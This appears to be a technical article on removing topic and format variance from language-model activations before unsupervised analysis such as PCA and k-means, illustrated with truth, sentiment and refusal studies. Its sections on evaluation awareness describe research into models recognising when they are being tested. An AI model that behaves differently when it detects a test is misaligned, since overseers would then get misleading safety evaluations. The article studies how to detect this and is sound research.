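# Removing topic and formatting variance before unsupervised analysis of activations

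## Why topic and format dominate unsupervised analysis

Unsupervised analysis of activations means searching for patterns in a language model's internal numbers without using labelled examples. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes an activation, which is a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. To get one activation for a whole text, analysts usually average its tokens' activations.

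Researchers like to work without labels because some properties are hard to label and others haven't been thought of yet. For example, an analyst might want to know whether a model represents true claims differently from false ones, but have no trustworthy answer key. The analyst therefore collects activations from many texts and runs a general-purpose method on them, hoping it will reveal the property of interest, called the target concept. Often it doesn't, because the two methods people usually try first, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, pick out the largest source of variation in the data. In a mixed set of texts, that tends to be subject matter, language or layout. This unwanted variation is called nuisance variance.

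### What PCA and k-means compute

An activation of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a vector of length one. Projecting a point onto a direction means multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the products, which gives a single number, the point's position along that direction. The variance of all the points' positions (their average squared distance from their mean) measures how spread out the data are along that direction.

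PCA first centres the activations by subtracting their mean. It then finds the direction with the largest variance, called the first principal component. Each later component is the direction with the largest variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones. PCA chooses these directions by variance alone, regardless of what they represent. If half the texts are French and half German, and language changes the activations more than anything else does, the first component will separate the two languages, even if the analyst is studying something else.

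K-means divides the points into k groups. It starts from k trial centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Each round lowers the within-cluster variance, which is the average squared distance from a point to its own centre. The total variance of the data is fixed, and it equals the within-cluster variance plus the between-cluster variance, which is the spread of the centres weighted by group size. Making the groups tighter therefore pushes their centres apart. To get two centres far apart, k-means has to split the data along a direction in which they already vary widely, so it favours high-variance directions, as PCA does by definition.

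### A small numerical model

Suppose that a text has only three properties, each with the values +1 and −1. Its topic, a, is law or cooking. Its format, b, is a bulleted list or running prose. The target concept, s, is whether its central claim is true or false. Both values of each property occur equally often, and the three properties are independent of one another. The activation is

h = m + 3a t + 2b f + s v + noise

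where m is the overall mean, and t, f and v are perpendicular directions of length one. The noise has variance 0.25 in every direction. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, assume the same additive form for document embeddings, the single vectors that some models produce for a whole text. Their version adds up content, observed confounders, unobserved confounders and noise, all uncorrelated.

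The projection of a centred activation onto t is 3a plus noise. Since a has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25, the variance along t is 9 + 0.25 = 9.25. The variance is 4.25 along f and 1.25 along v. A unit direction with components α, β and γ along t, f and v has variance 9α² + 4β² + γ² + 0.25. Because α² + β² + γ² is at most 1, this variance is largest along t. The first principal component is therefore t, which is topic. The second is format and the third is the target concept, followed by noise directions with variance 0.25 each.

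If k-means with two clusters splits the data by topic, the centres lie at m + 3t and m − 3t, six units apart. Two equal groups whose centres are a distance D apart have a between-cluster variance of D²/4, which is 9 here. A split by format gives 4, and a split by the target concept gives 1. No other split can give much more than 9, because the between-cluster variance of two groups never exceeds the variance of the data along the line joining their centres, and that variance is at most 9.25 in any direction.

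| Property | Variance along its direction | Squared distance between two texts that differ only in it, before noise | Between-cluster variance of a two-way split by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic (a) | 9.25 | 36 | 9 |
| Format (b) | 4.25 | 16 | 4 |
| Target concept (s) | 1.25 | 4 | 1 |

When all three are written in prose, a true legal text is much closer to a false legal text (squared distance 4) than to a true recipe (squared distance 36). Any method that groups texts by closeness will therefore put the two legal texts together.

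K-means can stop at a split that is not the best available, so the result depends on the starting centres. In this model, a split by format is stable, so an analyst who starts the algorithm near it will get format back. A split by the target concept is unstable because the two groups overlap slightly along v, which leaves some points close to the boundary. If the boundary tilts a little towards topic, topic determines which side those points fall on, and the tilt then roughly doubles each round while it is small. An unlucky start can therefore yield format instead of topic, but it is very unlikely to yield the target concept.

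The target concept is still easy to detect with labels. Along v the two groups lie at +1 and −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so a classifier trained on the right labels would sort about 98% of texts correctly. But the concept ranks third in variance, after topic and format. In a model this small, the analyst could find it by looking at the third component or by asking for more clusters. Four clusters reproduce the combinations of topic and format, a fifth splits one of those combinations by the target concept, and eight split all of them. This is harder in real collections, where fifty topics can occupy forty-nine directions and the analyst has no label to show which of the later components to examine. The components also match single concepts only when the concepts' variances differ. If topic and format had moved the activations equally far, every direction combining t and f would have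 had the same variance, and PCA could have returned any of them.

### Where the variance comes from

A language model learns by predicting words, so properties that help predict nearly every word have a large effect on its activations. Knowing that a text is in German helps with every word that follows, but few of those words depend on whether the text's central claim is false. Fan and colleagues explain incidental signals in embeddings the same way, saying that these signals occur often in training and help the model meet its objective.

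Language is the clearest case. Fan and colleagues ran PCA on embeddings of German and French summaries of Swiss court cases, produced by the multilingual model E5. The first component separated the two languages almost exactly. Subject matter could not explain the split, because the summaries came in pairs that described the same cases. K-means can also find such groups. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) used it to recover the language groups of two Swiss corpora without labels, though their clusters matched the nuisance groups less well in other collections. When a collection combines documents from several sources, clusters often follow the source.

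Vocabulary affects activations much as language does, but on a smaller scale. Legal texts share words that recipes lack, and the activations of those words shift each legal text's average activation in a common direction. A prompt template, the fixed wording that an experimenter wraps around each question, puts identical tokens at identical places in every text that uses it. If half the dataset uses one template and half another, each half gets its own shift, which the term 2b f describes. The effect is especially strong when an analyst reads only the last token, since that token may be a colon in one template and a question mark in the other.

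### Coordinates with very large values

Some of the variance has little to do with the text. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied four older models (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet) whose activations have 768 coordinates. They measured the cosine of the angle between two activations, called cosine similarity, which is a common measure of how alike they are. In the later layers, between one and five coordinates dominated this measure. In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99% of the expected similarity between randomly chosen tokens. In XLNet's final layer, the top coordinate averaged 180, while the rest averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

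A coordinate with a large variance can distort PCA and k-means, whereas a large average has no effect because PCA centres the data and k-means depends only on distances between points. Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether these "rogue dimensions" account for the differences in similarity between pairs of tokens. They deleted the most influential coordinate and compared the similarities before and after. The similarities without that coordinate explained under 5% of the variance in the originals in BERT's eleventh layer, and under 3% in XLNet's last layer. In GPT-2's last layer, the figure fell to 23% only after they deleted three coordinates. They reached similar conclusions using Euclidean distance, which k-means uses.

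These coordinates responded mostly to full stops and the first position in the input. In GPT-2 and XLNet, setting them to zero barely changed the model's predictions, so an analysis they dominate reveals little about what the model does with a text. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. After this step, similarities between words agreed better with human judgements in almost all layers.

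However, standardising only helps when the dominant variance sits in a few coordinates. Suppose that t, f and v in the numerical model each spread evenly over all d coordinates. Every coordinate then has the same variance, 14/d + 0.25, so standardising divides them all by the same number and topic still has the largest variance.

In newer models the extreme values tend to occur on particular tokens, especially the first, and researchers call them massive activations. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found them in models of 410 million to 120 billion parameters, with the first token's activation growing by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand. They also proved a lower bound on how much a single direction dominates the activations of one text. Suppose those activations are the rows of a matrix, M is the squared length of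 the first row, R is the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the other rows line up with the first. The strongest direction then accounts for at least M + αR of the total squared length, M + R. If M is a hundred times R, that is at least 99% of the total, regardless of the text's content.

The theorem concerns an uncentred matrix for one text, including its first token, so it doesn't directly apply to PCA on a centred dataset of many texts. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the large values to one layer in each model they examined. In Qwen3-4B, their main case, the first token's activation after that layer points in nearly the same direction for every input. Centring would remove most of that activation from a dataset made up only of first tokens, but if the dataset also included other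 tokens, the first principal component would separate the first tokens from the rest.

When activations are averaged over a text, the first token's large activation makes the average depend on the text's length. Suppose the first token's activation has 1,000 times the norm of an ordinary one. Its contribution to the average would be 10 times the ordinary norm in a 100-token text, but only 5 times in a 200-token text. The averages for two texts on the same subject and in the same format would then differ by 5 times the ordinary norm purely because one text is longer. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids this and has no drawback.

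Model designers may not eliminate massive activations any time soon. One hypothesis was that these activations arise because the same vector has to serve as both working space and output. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports a test in which models of 160 and 290 million parameters had a separate, protected channel for the output. The outlier reappeared inside the protected channel. Those models are small, but the result gives no reason to expect that a simple design change would remove the outliers from larger ones.

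### What raw clusters contain

The clusters published in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) let us check this argument against real activations. The researchers took about 210,000 word tokens from news text and sorted each layer's activations into 1,000 clusters using Ward's method. Like k-means, this method aims to keep within-cluster variance low, but it builds clusters by merging smaller ones. They counted a cluster as matching an existing linguistic category when 90% of its tokens belonged to that category. At the last layer, 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech, 23% matched a pattern of capital letters, and 3.5% consisted of words that open a sentence. Only 3.9% matched a category in WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. In the lowest layer, clusters based on shared strings of letters dominated.

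Those figures understate how meaningful the clusters are. Three annotators read 279 of the last layer's clusters and judged 87% of them meaningful. Most of their labels were semantic, some as specific as place names in Germany. But many clusters received several labels, such as country names that are also capitalised. An analyst who doesn't already know what to look for cannot tell which property produced such a cluster.

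Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*. They wanted to follow the phases of a mathematical solution, such as setting up the problem, manipulating symbols and checking the answer, so they ran k-means on the model's activations while it solved problems. The raw clusters largely followed individual words and symbols. In one sample solution, the raw activations and two standard re-encodings of them stayed in the same cluster for only 2.2 to 2.6 tokens on average, compared with 7.3 for their proposed method. Reducing the activations to their first 128 principal components beforehand did not help, as expected, because PCA keeps whatever varies most, which here was the wording. In a smaller model, Pythia-160M, raw token activations from exam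 questions grouped by part of speech but did not group clearly by exam subject.

In single-token activations, the word's identity and grammar usually account for more variation than topic does. Averaging over tokens changes this order. If word-level variation is roughly independent from token to token, averaging over n tokens divides its variance by n, but leaves unchanged any shift that all the tokens share, such as one due to topic. *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) shows this effect on 10,000 sentences from five domains. The activations were averaged within each sentence, then clustered with a Gaussian mixture model, a relative of k-means that also fits the shape of each cluster. With five clusters and no labels, the best language model's clusters matched the domains with 87.66% accuracy.

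When all the texts share a broad subject, the next-largest sources of variance account for more of the variation that remains. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) reports clusters of mathematics problems built from the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The clusters hardly matched the dataset's topic labels, with a normalised mutual information of 0.088 on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect match). Some clusters did concentrate on a topic such as group theory or integration, but the clusters also differed in problem format, solution length, symbol density and difficulty. No experiment varied format or length separately, so it is unclear which of these properties shaped the clusters.

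*Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) reports k-means clusters that follow the way a model reasons rather than the subject of the problem. This apparent exception is at least partly due to the procedure, which clusters solutions separately for each model and each source of problems, so differences between sources can't affect the clusters. In the numerical model, keeping only the legal texts similarly reduces the variance along t from 9.25 to 0.25, and format becomes the first component. Keeping only legal texts in prose makes the target concept the first component.

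### Four families of remedy

Analysts can deliberately produce that reordering in four main ways. They can write minimal pairs of texts that share a topic and format and differ only in the target concept. They can subtract the activation of one text in a pair from that of the other, which cancels m, 3a t and 2b f and leaves a multiple of v plus noise. They can use linear erasure to transform the activations of an existing dataset so that no linear classifier can recover topic or format from them. They can also use matched sampling, which means choosing texts so that topic and format are either fixed or have the same distribution in every group compared.

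## What makes a source of variation a nuisance

All four remedies require the analyst to decide beforehand which variation to remove. In the numerical model, topic and format are nuisances only because the analyst is studying truth. Someone studying legal language would want to keep topic and could discard truth. *Visual Representations* (2014), a theoretical paper on computer vision, similarly argues that the task determines which factors are nuisances in images, and that without a task the only optimal representation is the trivial one that stores all the data.

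A property of a text is a nuisance for a given question if changing only that property would change the activations but not the correct answer to the question. Nuisance variance is the variation in activations that such properties cause. Translating a recipe from French into German changes its activations a great deal but doesn't change whether its claims are true, so language is a nuisance in a study of truth.

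### Noise, confounders and parts of the target

A nuisance pushes activations along particular directions, whereas random noise has no preferred direction. In the numerical model, noise has a total variance of 250 across 1,000 coordinates, compared with 9 for topic. With enough texts, the first principal component still captures topic, because the noise variance in any single direction is only 0.25. The distinction is less clear in real activations, where part of what an analyst calls noise comes from properties nobody has named yet.

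A confounder is a nuisance that correlates with the target concept in the dataset. Suppose that 80% of the true texts are legal and 80% of the false ones are recipes. The mean activations of the true and false texts then differ by 2v + 3.6t, where v is the truth direction and t is the topic direction. This difference is a poor estimate of the truth direction because its cosine similarity is 0.87 with t and only 0.49 with v. PCA also mixes the two directions, and its first component is tilted about 12 degrees from t towards v. Removing topic from such a dataset can also remove part of the target concept.

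Researchers disagree about whether a confounder counts as a nuisance. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) defines a nuisance as a variable that affects the data but is statistically independent of the task variable. This definition excludes confounders. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) uses the word for variables that may correlate with the label. The broader definition suits unsupervised analysis better, because PCA returns a dominant property whether or not it correlates with the target.

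Correlation can't distinguish a confounder from a property that is part of the target concept, because both correlate with the concept. Suppose an analyst is studying politeness, and the polite texts in the dataset use "please" more often and are more often about deliveries. A text can be polite whatever its topic, so the delivery topic is a confounder. Removing "please" and similar phrases would remove much of the politeness, so those phrases are part of the target. This judgement depends on what the analyst means by politeness.

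### Topic and style trade places

When Fan and colleagues clustered newspaper articles, congressional bill summaries and executive orders, they wanted the clusters to match 21 policy categories such as education. Each text's source, jargon and style were nuisances. In *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for embeddings of writing style, topic is the nuisance. Clusters should follow authorship or register, and some tests include a distractor text that shares the others' topic but not their style.

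A model trained to recognise writing style can easily learn topic instead. In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) trained models to judge whether two Reddit comments had the same author. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a same-author pair gets a higher similarity score than a different-author pair, so chance is 0.5. A model trained without controlling for topic scored 0.79 when the different-author comments were picked at random, but only 0.58 when they came from the same conversation and so shared a topic. A model trained on same-conversation comments scored between 0.69 and 0.71 on every version of the test. Most of the uncontrolled model's apparent skill at recognising style therefore came from topic.

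*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) tests an authorship classifier on scientific abstracts that a model had rewritten in a neutral style from the same outlines. The classifier still identified the right author for 31.0% of them, against a ceiling of 53.2%. The paper therefore uses 31.0%, rather than chance, as the baseline for any claim about style.

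### Why removing variance is never fully unsupervised

These examples support a general argument:

- An analyst cannot tell from the data alone which variation matters.
- Any step that removes some variation and keeps the rest must therefore rely on knowledge or assumptions from elsewhere.
- So an analysis that follows such a step is not fully unsupervised.

Topic can be the nuisance in one study and style in another, even if both studies use the same Reddit comments. This supports the first claim, and a theorem about disentanglement supports it more strongly. Disentanglement means learning a representation in which each underlying factor, such as the colour or position of an object in an image, affects its own coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can do this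 for arbitrary data without some built-in assumption.

The theorem assumes at least two independent factors z₁, ..., z_d with a joint probability density, p(z) = p(z₁)···p(z_d). It shows that infinitely many one-to-one functions f give f(z) exactly the same distribution as z, even though almost everywhere each coordinate of f(z) depends on every factor. The simplest case has two independent Gaussian factors with mean 0 and variance 1. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Any dataset generated from the original factors could equally have come from these mixtures. A method that has only the data will give the same answer in both cases, and that answer cannot be disentangled with respect to both. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the result holds even with infinitely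 many samples.

Disentanglement may still be possible in practice despite the theorem because, as Locatello and colleagues point out, real data may have structure that a method with suitable assumptions can exploit. For example, linear independent component analysis recovers independent sources from their linear mixtures if the sources aren't Gaussian. The numerical model falls outside the theorem because its properties take only two values and so have no density. If its noise is Gaussian, independent component analysis could recover t, f and v from enough texts. But it would return three unnamed directions, and the analyst would still have to choose which one to study, so the first claim holds even where the theorem doesn't apply.

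Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without the true factor labels. These were small image models, so the results are weak evidence about language models, but an analyst comparing several ways of preprocessing activations has the same difficulty judging which one worked.

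The second claim holds even for automatic steps that need no labels, such as deleting the first few principal components. Deleting them makes sense only if the analyst believes that the largest variance is nuisance. That belief is correct for a study of truth in the numerical model and wrong for a study of topic.

The outside knowledge an analyst supplies can also be narrower than intended. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes an attempt to separate style from content in 20,000 news headlines. A language model wrote pairs of headlines that shared either content or style, but not both. When told to preserve style, the model mostly preserved grammatical structure, so the learned representation of style largely captured that structure and missed the broader writing choices the researchers wanted.

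Naming a nuisance makes an analysis partly supervised, but the analysis can still discover something, because naming a nuisance reveals far less than labelling the target. If language is independent of truth, knowing the language of every text gives no information about which texts are true. Nuisance labels are also easy to get. *Nuisance-Label Supervision* (2021) notes that they can come from the procedure that generated the data. For example, an analyst who wrapped each question in a template already knows which template was used.

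Labels for a confounder give more information about the target. In the example where topic and truth agree for 80% of texts, the topic label provides about 0.28 bits of the one bit needed to know whether a text is true. An analyst can also select the target by elimination. In the numerical model, only truth remains after topic and format are removed. Real activations vary with many more properties, so removing two of them usually doesn't determine which one the analysis will find.

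### Ranking the methods by the knowledge they need

*The Proxy Presumption* (2026) sorts remedies for text embeddings partly by what the analyst has. An analyst with nuisance labels can erase the nuisance, and one with pairs that keep the concept fixed while the nuisance varies can train on the comparison. Adding the two extremes to these cases gives a rough ranking by how much the analyst knows about the target, from least to most.

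| Knowledge required | What the analyst supplies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | At most an assumption about which variance is nuisance | PCA on raw activations; deleting the leading components |
| Nuisance labels | The topic, language or template of each text | Linear erasure; matched sampling |
| Pairing | Which texts belong together and what they share | Subtraction within contrast pairs |
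| Target labels | Which texts have the target concept | A trained classifier; minimal pairs with each member marked |

A contrast pair consists of two copies of a question, each followed by one of two opposite answers. The analyst doesn't need to know which answer is true, only that they can't both be true. This gives the analyst a strong hint about the target but doesn't identify it, because any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the consistency condition that a well-known method for such pairs relies on.

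Minimal pairs usually need more supervision. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes 16 pairs of prompts used to find a direction for whether a model is being tested. Both prompts in a pair set the same task and match in style, length and topic, but one presents the task as ordinary use and the other as a test. The analyst must know which prompt is which to subtract every pair in the same order, so the 16 pairs require 32 target labels as well as the matching.

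Some nuisances are hard to label or pair. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) proves that an analyst can still separate the factors of interest by supplying labels or suitable pairs for each of them and using one extra variable for everything else. The analyst doesn't have to name the nuisance but must know all the targets in advance, and an exploratory search is meant to discover them.

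### Language in a multilingual corpus

Language is a nuisance when Fan and colleagues look for summaries of the same Swiss court case, because translation doesn't change the case. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) lists several ways to remove variation due to language, including subtracting each language's mean and projecting out a small set of language directions.

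For other questions, language is evidence about the answer. Water boils at the same temperature whatever language the question is in, but the right answer to "which number do I call in an emergency?" depends on where the speaker lives, and their language is a clue to where that is. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) reports that existing cross-lingual alignment methods improved the transfer of universal knowledge but consistently worsened answers that depend on culture. Adjusting activations at selected layers recovered only part of the cultural knowledge. When a corpus contains both kinds of question, an analyst cannot classify language as a nuisance for the whole corpus.

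### The topic of a request in studies of refusal

Researchers who study why chat models refuse requests often subtract the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean on harmful ones. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) does this with last-token activations from 450 harmful and 450 ordinary requests. The two sets come from different datasets and differ in subject and wording as well as in whether the model refuses. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026), a classifier that used only the words in each prompt separated the harmful and harmless prompts of an earlier refusal study with an AUROC of 0.993, and prompt length alone reached 0.799.

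Subject and wording are therefore confounders here, but whether harmfulness is one depends on the question. It is part of the answer if we are asking what makes a model refuse. It is a confounder if we are asking how the model represents its decision to refuse, provided the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) presents evidence that models do. Activations at the last token of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the last token of the template text that follows it clustered by whether the model refused.

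*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared four models and found that refusal tracked harm in two and broader moral content in a third, while the fourth was unclear. One of the harm results came from an intervention, and the other was only a correlation. If the differences are real, a request's moral content could be a nuisance in one model and part of the target in another. An analyst needs an experiment to find out what a model's refusals depend on, unlike the meaning of politeness, which the analyst can decide by thinking about it.

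### Prompt format in studies of test recognition

A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test can make safety evaluations misleading, so researchers look for signs of recognition in its activations. Many compare activations on benchmark questions with those on ordinary user requests. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, so a classifier trained to separate the two groups could succeed by detecting the layout.

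Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied context and format separately. She took benchmark questions from three standard test sets and casual user requests from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats, and matched the two groups in length. For the other two combinations of context and format, she had a language model rewrite user requests as benchmark questions, and used the opening turns of a dialogue test called MuTual as casual test prompts. She then trained two linear classifiers on last-token activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first used only the usual contrast between benchmark questions and casual user requests. The second used all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label.

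| Prompts | Context | Format | Labelled "test" after usual training | Labelled "test" after training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual openings | Test | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Rewritten user requests | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Original user requests | Ordinary use | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The usual classifier followed format almost perfectly. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the classifier was responding to the template rather than to formality. This is strong evidence against the usual contrast, at least in this one model. The second classifier's success is less informative because all the ordinary prompts came from ShareGPT and none of the test prompts did, so it may have learned to recognise ShareGPT's content. It also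 had training examples from all four groups, whereas the usual classifier had to generalise to two unfamiliar ones.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) used the same design, with 5,733 prompts and 32 model runs, but scored the models' own verdicts instead of their activations. The best model had an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 0.491, compared with 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts.

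On a different dataset, Nayan and colleagues found that classifiers trained on activations kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 after prompt rewrites that badly disrupted the models' answers. They conclude that a representation of test context survives the change in format. But Noël found that word counts alone separate the original prompts in that dataset with an AUROC of 0.993, helped by words such as "choice" and "would". If enough of those words survived the rewriting, the classifiers could have succeeded without any representation of being tested.

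Models may also use format to recognise a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked models to explain why they had classified prompts as tests or ordinary use. Formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the stated reasons in models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, compared with about 60% in models near 12 billion. Stated reasons don't always match what a model computes, but if these do, whether format is a nuisance depends on the question. An analyst should remove format when studying whether a model can recognise a test without it, but keep it when studying how small models recognise tests, because they probably rely mostly on format.

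## Minimal pairs: writing texts that differ only in the concept

In the numerical model, a true legal text and a false legal text, both in prose, form a minimal pair because they differ only in the target concept. In a dataset of such pairs, each topic and each format occurs equally often among true and false texts, so neither topic nor format can be a confounder.

Pairing alone doesn't reduce the variance in topic. If half the pairs are about law and half about cooking, the variance along t is still 9.25, and PCA on all the texts still returns topic first. The analyst also has to either keep topic the same across pairs, usually by writing them all from one template, or subtract one member's activation from the other's within each pair.

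### Templates, edits and generated text

The strictest way to build pairs is to use a template in which only one word changes. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used "The city of [city] is in [country]" and filled in either the right country or a wrong one. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) uses single-word pairs such as "accept" and "accepts". These have no surrounding sentence to control, but few concepts can be expressed in one word.

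Analysts can also make a pair by editing an existing text, changing as few words as possible. People can do this by hand, and a program can do it for concepts that depend on particular words. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) used a program for seven of its 17 concepts, including hedging and causation. The program removed or replaced the words that marked the concept in a real passage, and the two versions had to be within 25 tokens of each other in length. For the other ten, such as academic tone, the signal is spread through the whole text, so the negative examples were unrelated passages from other sources.

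Classifiers detected six concepts almost perfectly, all from the unpaired group, but performed near chance on five of the seven paired concepts. Agarwal concludes that the models represent those five poorly. But the unpaired concepts may have been easy partly because their positive and negative passages came from different sources. No concept in the benchmark has both paired and unpaired data, so the results can't separate these explanations.

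The third option is to have a language model write both texts. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes a procedure in which researchers define a concept, write example templates, generate 50 pairs, review them and adjust the prompt. They then relabel the generated texts and discard any that mention the concept explicitly, since a classifier could otherwise succeed by detecting its name.

| Construction | Topic | Length | Syntax | Position of the change | Final token |
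|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Fixed | Fixed if the swapped words have equally many tokens | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed unless the slot comes last |
| Edited text | Fixed | Nearly fixed | Mostly fixed | Differs from pair to pair | Usually fixed |
| Text from a language model | Fixed if the prompt specifies it | Varies unless checked | Varies | No single position | Fixed only if the analyst adds one |

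The final token matters because many analysts use only its activation. Marks and Tegmark used the activation at the full stop that ended every statement. When they used the last word's activation instead, the leading components sometimes grouped statements by that word. For example, statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether they were true or false.

### What still differs after a careful edit

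Consider the pair "The city of Paris is in France." and "The city of Paris is in Egypt."

- Topic: both statements say where Paris is, but only one mentions Egypt.
- Length: both have seven words. The analyst still has to check that the model's tokenizer splits the two country names into equally many tokens.
- Syntax and position: these are identical, as the seventh word is the only one that changes.
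- Final token: both end in a full stop, although its activation also carries information about the words before it.
- Vocabulary: the country names differ.
- Plausibility: "France" is a far more likely continuation than "Egypt".

Adding a second pair stops the country's name from predicting truth. If the dataset also contains "The city of Cairo is in Egypt." and "The city of Cairo is in France.", each country appears once in a true statement and once in a false one. But plausibility still varies with truth, because the true statement is the more likely text in both pairs. In Marks and Tegmark's city statements, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text. A direction that separates these statements could therefore represent truth, plausibility or both.

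### Early results on sentiment and truth

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) showed that simple unsupervised methods can find a concept in a sufficiently controlled dataset. The paper used prompts of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is", with both slots filled by positive words or both by negative ones. It ran PCA and two-cluster k-means on the activations at the adjective, then compared the resulting directions with the difference between the positive and negative means, which was computed using labels. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity with this difference was 0.95 for the first principal component and 0.83 for the line joining the two k-means centres.

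The k-means direction came from only 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, but it also worked on ordinary web text, where 78% of the tokens with the most extreme positions along it had the expected sentiment according to GPT-4. To test whether a model used these directions, Tigges and colleagues swapped the part of the activation along each direction between positive and negative film-review phrases in Pythia-1.4B. This reversed the model's classification in 15% of cases for k-means and 12% for PCA. The mean difference, which uses labels, reached 17%, and a direction trained specifically to change the output reached 54%. Ignoring labels therefore reduced the effect only slightly, but all the simple methods missed much of what the model used. The choice of adjectives also partly replaced labels, because every adjective was clearly positive or negative.

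Marks and Tegmark did the same for truth in the LLaMA-2 models. Each of their main datasets had one template and one topic. In the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, the first two principal components separated true statements from false ones. A template wasn't always enough, because in the 7-billion-parameter model, statements comparing two numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

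### What negated statements revealed

Marks and Tegmark then inserted "not" into the statements. In layer 12 of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false negated statements separated along an axis roughly perpendicular to the main axis of the city dataset. If the main axis represented only truth, it should have separated the negated statements too. The two axes pointed in opposite directions in earlier layers and lined up in later ones. One explanation Marks and Tegmark offer is a second feature, such as the close association between Paris and France, which accompanies truth in "Paris is in France" but falsehood in "Paris is not in France".

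Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a model of the activation:

h ≈ μ + τ g + τp q

Here μ is the mean for the statement's topic and polarity (affirmative or negated). τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction. The product τp is +1 whenever the claim without "not" is true, so q tracks the truth of that claim.

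The model explains why the axes rotate. The difference between true and false statements is 2(g + q) in the affirmative set and 2(g − q) in the negated set. The dot product of these differences is 4(|g|² − |q|²). The angle between the two axes is therefore right when g and q are equally long, obtuse when q is longer, and acute when g is longer.

Bürger and colleagues also ran PCA on activations from LLaMA3-8B. They subtracted the mean of each topic and polarity, then averaged the true and the false statements separately. The first two components accounted for over 60% of the remaining variance, compared with about 10% in the raw activations, and had cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.97 with g and q. This is good evidence that two directions account for most of the difference between true and false statements in these datasets. The averaging step used the truth labels, so this wasn't unsupervised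 discovery.

Later work suggests that the balance between the two directions depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how much truth-related variance each direction explained in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, q explained about 38% and g about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, g dominated. If the directions are perpendicular and these shares are proportional to their squared lengths, the cosine between the affirmative and negated axes would be about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. This matches the rotation that Marks and Tegmark saw in an older model. Even with excellent pairs, an analyst who reads an early layer may therefore mistake the truth of the underlying claim for the truth of the statement.

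Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, used statements with all four combinations of a right or wrong country and the presence or absence of "not". They found separate directions in Llama-2-7B for the truth of the statement, the truth of the underlying claim, and the presence of "not". Their method guarantees that these directions are perpendicular, so the perpendicularity isn't evidence about the model.

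### Rosetta Concept Pairs

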